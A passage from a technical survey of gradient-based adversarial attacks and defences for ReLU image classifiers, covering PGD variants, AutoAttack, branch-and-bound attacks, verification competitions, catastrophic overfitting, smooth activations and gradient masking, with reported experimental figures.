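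They attribute this to where each run starts. A run succeeds only if gradient steps from its starting point lead to an adversarial example, and such starting points are probably rarer when adversarial examples exist only near the edge of the allowed set. If these starting points make up a tenth of the set, a single run has a 90% chance of failing, but the chance that 44 independent runs all fail is about 1%. Some of the misses may therefore be due to too few restarts.

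### Other reasons for a failed attack

If a class outscores the correct one somewhere in the box, but a long run of sign steps on the margin between them fails to find such a point, the margin's gradient must change somewhere in the box. In practice, attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to region boundaries.

One reason gradient attacks miss adversarial examples is that the loss saturates. For two classes and a margin of 20, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is about two billionths as long as the gradient of the margin. A sign step ignores this length, but if the computer rounds the gradient to zero, the step is zero too.

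This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which the gradient is tiny or misleading even though adversarial examples are close. Tjeng and colleagues note that researchers later broke several defences that had seemed successful, some of them by getting around obscured gradients. Activation regions can also contribute, since the gradient is zero wherever the current linear piece is flat, but in that case the search fails before it crosses any boundary.

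The rule that turns gradients into steps matters as well. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, compared three rules, each with seven steps:

- Ordinary PGD adds the signs of the gradient and clips the perturbation to the limit after each step.
- The second rule adds the gradient itself and clips in the same way.
- The third also adds the gradient itself but keeps an unclipped running total, and clips only the copy that goes into the network.

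With the third rule, a pixel whose running total is three times the limit stays at the limit even if the next gradient points slightly the other way. The second rule discards the excess each time, so it loses track of how strongly earlier gradients favoured that direction.

On one robust CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 16/255, the measured accuracy under attack was 14.19 per cent with ordinary PGD, 19.11 with the second rule and 13.37 with the third. The results differed by nearly six points even though the network and its regions were the same. Yang and colleagues tuned the step size for every rule, but only ordinary PGD started from a random point. The second rule was unusually weak on this network. Over all 19 combinations of network and limit, the third rule improved on ordinary PGD by at most 1.15 points.

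### AutoAttack and the choice of target class

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks so that a weakness in one matters less. Melamed and colleagues counted the maximum number of forward passes (evaluations of the network) and backward passes (gradient calculations) that each attack uses per image.

| Attack | Target classes | Forward passes | Backward passes |
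|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with the classification loss | None | 100 | 100 |
| APGD with a rescaled margin | 9 | 900 | 900 |
| FAB | 9 | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square | None | 5,000 | 0 |

APGD is a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and continues from the best point so far, so the user doesn't have to choose a schedule. The rescaled margin is the margin divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change it, which removes one way the loss can saturate. FAB searches for the nearest adversarial example instead of the highest loss within the limit. Square tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it.

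The standard version makes only one APGD run per target class. It also targets only the nine classes with the highest scores after the predicted one, although ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Melamed and colleagues examined this choice. Let $m_j$ be the score of the predicted class minus that of class $j$. If the network were affine, the nearest input at which class $j$ draws level would be at the Euclidean distance

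$$\frac{m_j}{\|\nabla m_j\|}.$$

A class that is 5 points behind, with a margin gradient of length 5, is at distance 1. A class that is only 2 points behind, with a margin gradient of length 1, is at distance 2. AutoAttack would rank the second class ahead of the first, although the first is closer.

The MALT attack computes this distance for the 100 highest-scoring incorrect classes, then runs APGD with each of the nine nearest as the target. In two of the paper's ImageNet examples, the target classes that worked ranked only 18th and 52nd by score.

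Across nine robust models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MALT lowered the measured robust accuracy by 0 to 0.07 percentage points compared with AutoAttack, or at most seven images out of 10,000. MALT also succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, with a maximum of 1,900 passes instead of 9,727. The choice of target class therefore explains very few failures on these models. Square found no adversarial examples that MALT missed, so there is also no sign that masked gradients were a problem.

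The result is also consistent with fairly steady gradients in these models, but the ranking is a modest test of that, because the linear prediction only has to put a suitable class among the first nine, and APGD then computes new gradients as it runs. Both attacks also rely mainly on gradients, so we can't tell from their close agreement how many adversarial examples both miss.

### What stronger attacks recover

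The two CIFAR-10 networks in the table provide a more direct test. In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (2022), Huan Zhang, Shiqi Wang and colleagues attacked them again using AutoAttack and two versions of PGD that target each rival class, with 1,000 steps and 500 random restarts. They then tried to prove the remaining images robust with α,β-CROWN, a program that bounds a network's output over the allowed set.

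On the small convolutional network, the attacks succeeded on 1,071 correctly classified images, and the verifier proved that all the others were robust, so the attacks missed no vulnerable image. The earlier PGD attack of Tjeng and colleagues had succeeded on only 909. On the residual network, the stronger attacks succeeded on 463 images and left one unresolved, while the earlier PGD attack succeeded on 359.

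None of these attacks searches over activation patterns, so a more thorough search of the input space could have prevented the earlier misses, about 15 and 22 per cent of the vulnerable images. Local optima created by region boundaries may have trapped individual PGD runs, but changing the starting point, target or loss avoided them. The comparison doesn't show which of these changes helped most.

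### Searching for the examples that remain

The same paper describes BaB-Attack, which searches activation patterns for adversarial examples on images that the strong attacks can't break and the verifier can't prove robust. It organises the patterns as a tree in which each branch fixes one more unit as on or off. α,β-CROWN then computes a lower bound on the margin over all inputs that match the units fixed so far. If the bound is positive, the branch contains no adversarial examples, so the search discards it.

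BaB-Attack starts at the top of the tree and fixes eight units at a time, which divides each branch into up to 256 smaller ones. It continues with a random selection of these branches, favouring those with the lowest bounds. It then passes the most promising branches to a mixed-integer solver, with far fewer units left to fix.

A second search runs upwards from the bottom of the tree. PGD first supplies a pool of near misses, which are perturbed images whose margin is small but still positive. Further PGD steps from these images had not helped. The search takes the activation pattern of one near miss, lets a unit switch only if its state differs within the pool, and uses the solver to find the lowest margin.

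The table shows the results for six small convolutional networks, each with 10,000 test images. A and B are MNIST networks with a limit of 0.3, and the others are CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 2/255. Both searches had up to an hour per image.

| Network | Broken by the strong attacks | Unresolved | Then broken by BaB-Attack | Then broken by a standard exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,576 | 47 | 20 | 20 |
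| B | 2,271 | 616 | 32 | 20 |
| C | 1,664 | 151 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1,643 | 265 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2,069 | 914 | 6 | 3 |
| F | 4,207 | 1,207 | 26 | 9 |

The strong attacks broke 13,430 images, and BaB-Attack broke another 88 of the 3,200 that remained. The strong attacks therefore missed at least 0.65 per cent of the vulnerable images. If every unresolved image were vulnerable, they would have missed 19 per cent. The true figure lies somewhere between, and an unsuccessful hour of searching gives little evidence of where.

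Some of these misses also had simpler causes. With more queries than AutoAttack allows, Square found adversarial examples for seven of the unresolved images, and two other input-space attacks found them for two each.

The second search, which started from near misses, gives the best evidence that local optima caused other PGD failures. On network B, the search from the top alone found adversarial examples for 6 images, and the two searches together found them for 31. Many adversarial examples therefore had activation patterns close to those where PGD had stopped. We would expect this if PGD had settled in a local optimum and escaping it required several units to switch together.

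### Newer competitions and larger networks

BaB-Attack has since become part of the verifier α,β-CROWN, according to Zhang's slides, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*. α,β-CROWN won the annual verification competition in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). It won again in 2026, among 13 tools.

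The competition scores don't provide a newer estimate of what gradient attacks miss, because a tool earns ten points for a valid adversarial example whether it used a quick search or an exact one. It also earns ten points for proving that none exists. Tools often combine quick and exact methods. NNV, for example, first tests a fixed number of sampled inputs and runs its main analysis, which takes more computation, only if none of them is an adversarial example.

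The 2026 competition also changed how it checks adversarial examples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Earlier editions allowed inputs slightly outside the limit, so one tool could present an adversarial example where another had correctly proved there was none. Inputs must now meet the limit exactly. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the example still scores but no longer counts against another tool's proof. Such rules affect the gap between gradient and exact results because PGD tends to miss examples near the limit, where the margin may be only just below zero.

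All these comparisons are biased towards networks that are easy to analyse. Certified training keeps most units stable, which helps the solver and may also make the network easier to attack by gradient. Without enough stable units, a solver can run out of time even on a small network. The solver of Tjeng and colleagues did so on 16 per cent of the images for the MNIST network with 500 ReLUs. Setting 80 per cent of the network's first-layer weights and 25 per cent of its output weights to zero reduced that to 3 per cent and hardly changed the test error, but the lower figure applies only to the modified network.

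Nobody has exact results for large networks to compare gradient attacks with. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming only on smaller networks, and Zhang and colleagues did not design BaB-Attack for large vision models. The robust accuracy of 59.84 per cent measured with MALT for a Swin-L model on ImageNet is therefore only an upper limit, and the true value could be much lower.

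## Training and smoothing experiments that change how well the gradient predicts

Comparing attacks on a fixed network can't fully separate the effect of region crossings from the effects of a poor loss or too few restarts. Some researchers have instead changed the network, or how software computes its gradient, and measured the effect on attacks.

### Linear networks can be weak or robust

If a network is affine over the whole box of allowed inputs, with margin $m$ and margin gradient $g$, FGSM reaches the lowest possible margin, $m-\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. Such a network can still be vulnerable if its gradient is large. With $m=2$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\sum_i|g_i|=30$, the lowest margin is $-1$, so a single step finds an adversarial example. If the sum is 10, the lowest margin is 1 and no attack within the box can succeed.

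Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, also distinguish between a gradient's stability and its size. Training that only stabilizes the gradient may make a network easier to attack, because gradient steps then work as predicted. To make the network more robust, training must also reduce the gradient's size relative to the margin.

### Training that enlarges activation regions

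Lee and colleagues' method pushes region boundaries away from the training images. The distance to the nearest boundary (the smallest $|z_i|/\|\nabla z_i\|$) is difficult to maximise directly, partly because only the nearest unit affects it. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a constant doesn't move its boundary. It is therefore possible to ask for $|z_i|\ge1$ and then only reduce the length of $\nabla z_i$. This leads to a penalty that training adds to the classification loss:

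$$\frac{\lambda}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\Bigl[\|\nabla z_i\|^2+C\max(0,\,1-|z_i|)\Bigr].$$

The set $I$ contains either all hidden units or those with the largest penalties, and $\lambda$ and $C$ control the strength. The table shows the effect on a four-layer MNIST network.

| Training | Accuracy | Median distance to nearest boundary | Linear regions containing the 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
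| Normal | 98% | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| With penalty, $C=0.25$ | 98% | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| With penalty, $C=1$ | 97% | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

The median distance grew about 15-fold without loss of accuracy and about 50-fold when accuracy fell by one percentage point. But an FGSM step that changes all 784 pixels by 0.1 has length 2.8, 94 times the largest median in the table. In the last network, some images of a 1 and a 7 shared a region. Hanin and Rolnick's assumption that inputs in the same region rarely belong to different classes may therefore fail once training has enlarged the regions.

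Lee and colleagues also trained an 18-layer residual network on photographs from the 256 classes of Caltech-256, and looked for the largest change in the gradient when each pixel could change by up to 8/256. They had to use a genetic algorithm because the input gradient of a ReLU network is constant inside each region, so its derivative is zero there and can't guide the search. The penalty reduced the median largest change by 6 per cent, from 1,118 to 1,047. They did not divide the change by the length of the starting gradient, so shorter gradients alone could explain the reduction.

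Lee and colleagues report that, of 1,024 images perturbed in this way, 40 changed label with the penalty and 42 without it. They searched for perturbations that distort the gradient, not ones that change the label, so these counts do not test robustness.

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, aimed at robustness directly. Let $d_B$ be the distance to the nearest region boundary and $d_D$ the distance at which the current affine map would change the class, with a negative sign for misclassified images. Their penalty is

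$$\max\Bigl(0,1-\frac{d_B}{\gamma_B}\Bigr)+\max\Bigl(0,1-\frac{d_D}{\gamma_D}\Bigr),$$

where $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$ are target distances. For a correctly classified image with $d_D\le d_B$, the nearest input with a different label lies at distance $d_D$, within the starting region. Otherwise $d_B$ is a guaranteed safe distance.

They also trained networks without the $d_B$ term to find out what the larger regions contribute. The table compares the average distance a verifier could prove safe with the average distance at which the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded.

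| Network | Proven safe, full penalty | Proven safe, $d_D$ term only | Attack distance, full penalty | Attack distance, $d_D$ term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer | 0.69 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| MNIST, 10 layers | 0.48 | 0.20 | 1.48 | 1.62 |
| Traffic signs, 1 layer | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Traffic signs, 10 layers | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 layer | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
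| Fashion-MNIST, 10 layers | 0.68 | 0.13 | 1.18 | 1.15 |

Enlarging the regions made robustness easier to prove in every network, increasing the provable distance by a factor of 1.4 to 5.3. It did not consistently make the networks harder to attack, as the attack distance increased in three networks, decreased in two and stayed the same in one.

The exact solver also benefited from more units keeping one state throughout the allowed set. On a normally trained convolutional network for MNIST, it ran for almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images and verified about 1 per cent of them. On versions trained with the penalty at various strengths, it took 35 to 79 minutes and verified at least 99.3 per cent.

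One of the traffic-sign networks also shows how a gradient attack performs when region boundaries do not interfere. For 12,596 of its 12,630 test images, the nearest adversarial example lay inside the starting region, so the best possible attack was one step of the right length along the margin gradient. The Carlini–Wagner attack still returned perturbations at least 10 per cent longer than the optimum for 18.5 per cent of the images. The attack's loss and choice of steps are the likely reasons, because no boundary lay in the way. The limits on pixel values may also have contributed, since the formula for the optimum ignores them.

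### Penalising the linearisation error

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the error itself instead of the distance to a boundary. For a classification loss $\ell$, their measure of nonlinearity is the largest linearisation error over all allowed perturbations:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\delta}\bigl|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\bigr|.$$

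No allowed perturbation can change the loss by more than $|\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$. Training therefore minimises

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,\bigl|\delta^*\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\bigr|,$$

where $\delta^*$ is the perturbation with the largest error. The $\lambda$ term makes the loss more linear, and the $\mu$ term reduces the change that the gradient predicts. A thousand crossings that hardly affect the loss add almost nothing to this penalty, while a single one that reverses a steep slope adds a lot.

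On ImageNet, their network classified 47 per cent of images correctly under a strong attack with a limit of 4/255, and training was much faster than PGD-based adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, they reported about 53 per cent, and Croce and Hein later measured almost the same accuracy with AutoAttack, a stronger attack. If a misleading gradient had caused the original result, AutoAttack would probably have measured a lower accuracy.

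### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD-based adversarial training computes several input gradients for each weight update. Training on FGSM examples needs only one, but it can suddenly fail. Within one pass through the training data, the network loses almost all its resistance to PGD while still classifying FGSM examples correctly. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) call this catastrophic overfitting.

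A single ReLU is enough to create this situation. Let $t$ be the distance moved in the FGSM direction, with a limit of 1, and let the margin be

$$m(t)=1-4t+8\max\bigl(0,\,t-\tfrac12\bigr).$$

The slope at the start is $-4$, so the linear prediction for the margin at $t=1$ is $-3$. But the unit switches on at $t=1/2$, and the true margin is back at 1 by $t=1$. FGSM training evaluates the loss only at this end point, where the classification is correct, so it does not penalise the dip to $-1$ at $t=1/2$. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches the dip in two steps.

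Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, showed that the failure doesn't require a deep network. It can occur with one convolutional layer and a few filters, and even a single filter can make the network highly nonlinear near an input. They measure gradient alignment as

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\cos\bigl(\nabla\ell(x),\,\nabla\ell(x+\eta)\bigr)\bigr],$$

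where $\eta$ is a random point in the box of allowed perturbations. In the example above, the gradient keeps its sign on three quarters of the interval from $-1$ to 1 and reverses on the rest, so the alignment is 0.5.

When training included a penalty for low alignment, catastrophic overfitting did not occur, and FGSM training also worked with larger perturbation limits. This narrowed the gap to PGD training but did not close it. The input gradient of a ReLU network is constant within a region, but it still depends on the weights, so the penalty works. The penalty slows each weight update because the update has to differentiate through a gradient.

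Wong and colleagues tried to prevent the failure by starting each FGSM step from a random point in the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this helps mainly because it shortens the perturbation. With a step of $1.25\varepsilon$ and clipping at $\varepsilon$, the final perturbation is about 89 per cent as long as a full FGSM step. The failure still occurs when $\varepsilon$ is large enough.

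More recently, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, linked the failure to gradients concentrated in a few coordinates. If almost the whole gradient lies in one of 3,072 coordinates, a sign step is about 55 times as long as a step in that coordinate alone, but the predicted change is only a little larger. The longer step can cross many more boundaries. Their method adapts the shape of the step to how concentrated the gradient is, and they report strong robustness without random starts or an alignment penalty.

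Low alignment doesn't always mean that training has failed in this way. The network that Durgule trained with PGD at a limit of 0.2 had unsteady gradients but resisted PGD better than the network with steadier ones.

### What smooth activations change

A common smooth replacement for the ReLU is softplus, $\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta u})$. Its slope rises continuously from 0 to 1, so the gradient no longer jumps. But most of the rise, from 0.1 to 0.9, occurs in a band of width $4.4/\beta$ around zero. With $\beta=100$ the band is only 0.044 wide, and a step that moves a pre-activation across it changes the slope almost as much as crossing a ReLU boundary would. Softplus and ReLU never differ by more than $\ln 2/\beta$, so for a unit that starts well outside the band, the linearisation error is also nearly the same as with ReLU.

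The valley $10|x_1|-x_2$ shows how much the width of the band matters. The table gives the result of one gradient step of size 0.02 from $x_1=0.05$ with softplus in place of the ReLUs. The last column gives the step size below which every gradient step lowers the objective.

| Activation | $x_1$ after one step | Guaranteed step size |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −0.150 | none |
| Softplus, $\beta=100$ | −0.147 | 0.004 |
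| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | 0.001 | 0.04 |

With $\beta=100$ the input overshoots the floor almost as far as with the ReLU. With $\beta=10$ it lands next to the floor and can then move along it without zigzagging, but this smaller $\beta$ changes the function more.

Xie, Tan and colleagues argue in *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) that the ReLU's abrupt change of slope weakens adversarial training. They first kept the ReLU in the forward pass, which computes the output, and used the slope of a smooth function only in the backward pass, which computes gradients. This improved robustness even though the trained network was still an ordinary ReLU network. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function in both passes raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 33.0 to 42.3 per cent, and its accuracy on unperturbed images by 0.9 points.

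These experiments used the smoother gradients both to find adversarial examples and to update the weights, so the overall gain doesn't show how much better the input gradient became at predicting the loss. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) also used the smooth SiLU in their most robust networks, but they combined it with larger models and averaged weights.

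### Backward passes that ignore ReLU switches

Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, changed only the attacker's backward pass. They computed the output normally but, from a chosen layer onwards, computed the gradient as if the ReLUs were absent. This replaces some of the $D$ matrices in the matrix product for the input gradient with the identity. The result is no longer the gradient at the current input, but it depends less on which units are active there.

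The altered gradient was meant to find adversarial examples on one network that also fool another, and it did so more often than the ordinary gradient. The two networks have different activation patterns, so a direction that depends strongly on one network's pattern may be useless on the other. Transfer also requires that the two networks have learned similar features. In a network with one hidden layer, ignoring whether each ReLU is on or off gives the direction $\sum_i a_iw_i$, which is the same for every input. Bubeck and colleagues had already proposed this direction for random networks.

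The altered gradient can also help on the original network. An earlier example was the function

$$q(x)=\max(0,x+5)-5\max(0,x)$$

on which gradient descent from $x=-0.01$ goes left to a plateau and misses the endless descent to the right of the ridge at $x=0$. If the backward pass ignores both switches, it returns $1-5=-4$, and descent goes right, over the ridge. But it returns $-4$ at $x=-3$ as well, where a step to the right leads uphill unless it is long enough to clear the ridge. Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, found that the altered gradient can speed up both attacks and training, at least in the settings they analysed.

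### When the second derivative is missing

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, encountered another problem with piecewise-linear networks. They attacked a defence that cleans each image before classification by taking 1,500 small, noisy steps down the gradient of an energy network $U$:

$$x\leftarrow x-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x)+\eta\cdot\text{noise}.$$

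An attacker has to differentiate through all the cleaning steps. The derivative of one step is $I-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2U(x)$. If $U$ uses leaky ReLUs, its second derivative is zero inside every region, so software returns the identity matrix for each step. The full gradient then equals the gradient from BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), an attack that leaves the cleaning steps out of the backward pass. The derivative doesn't include the jumps in $\nabla U$ at region boundaries, through which a change in the image affects the cleaning.

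A shorter step could make the gradient's prediction accurate in the earlier examples, but a shorter attack step does not help here because the derivative lacks the information about the boundaries regardless of step length.

Du and colleagues retrained the energy network with a smoothed leaky ReLU, whose second derivative is not zero. On 510 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 8/255, the retrained network's accuracy was 49.80 per cent under BPDA and 6.08 per cent under the full-gradient attack. They compare the 6.08 per cent with the 54.90 per cent reported in earlier work, but that figure is for the original network, which used ordinary leaky ReLUs. They attacked the original network only with BPDA, under which its accuracy was 53.50 per cent, so its true robustness is unknown.

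They offer vanishing gradients as a further explanation, because the leaky ReLU has a slope of only 0.05 for negative inputs and these slopes multiply across layers. But their smoothed version has an even smaller slope there, 0.02, so vanishing gradients cannot explain why it gave the attack better gradients. The second derivative is a more convincing explanation. The smoothed unit's slope still changes quickly, from 0.16 to 0.86 as its input goes from $-0.01$ to 0.01, but gradually enough to affect the gradients computed in the backward pass.

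### Classifiers trained with rewards

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. For each image, training samples a class, half the time from the network's predictions and otherwise uniformly at random, and gives a reward if the class is correct. On CIFAR-10, this raised a six-layer convolutional network's accuracy under PGD attack from 5.00 to 55.77 per cent and lowered its accuracy without an attack from 90.74 to 88.50 per cent.

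Most of this robustness disappeared under other attacks. PGD examples computed from the reward-trained network's own gradients left its accuracy at 48.84 per cent, but those that Zou and colleagues computed on the normally trained network reduced it to 8.29 per cent. PGD on the reward-trained network had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 40 per cent of the images. Under AutoAttack, the two networks were almost equally accurate, at 11.96 per cent with rewards and 11.60 per cent without.

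During an attack, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 on the normally trained network but around $-0.2$ on the reward-trained one. PGD therefore probably zigzagged on the reward-trained network, which may explain why it failed. AutoAttack's APGD may have done better partly because it can shorten its steps, whereas PGD always took steps of length 0.3.

The rewards may not have caused the unstable gradients. The reward-trained networks had 2,000 passes through the data and the others only 100, so the longer training could also be responsible. Zou and colleagues also did not count region boundaries, and their theoretical bound on the growth of the loss assumes that the gradient changes at a limited rate, which is not true of a ReLU network.

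Combining rewards with adversarial training gave a more durable gain. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.41 per cent, compared with 19.55 per cent for adversarial training without rewards. Part of this gain is probably real robustness, because AutoAttack does not depend only on gradients. Training a network adversarially for equally long without rewards would show how much the rewards themselves contributed.
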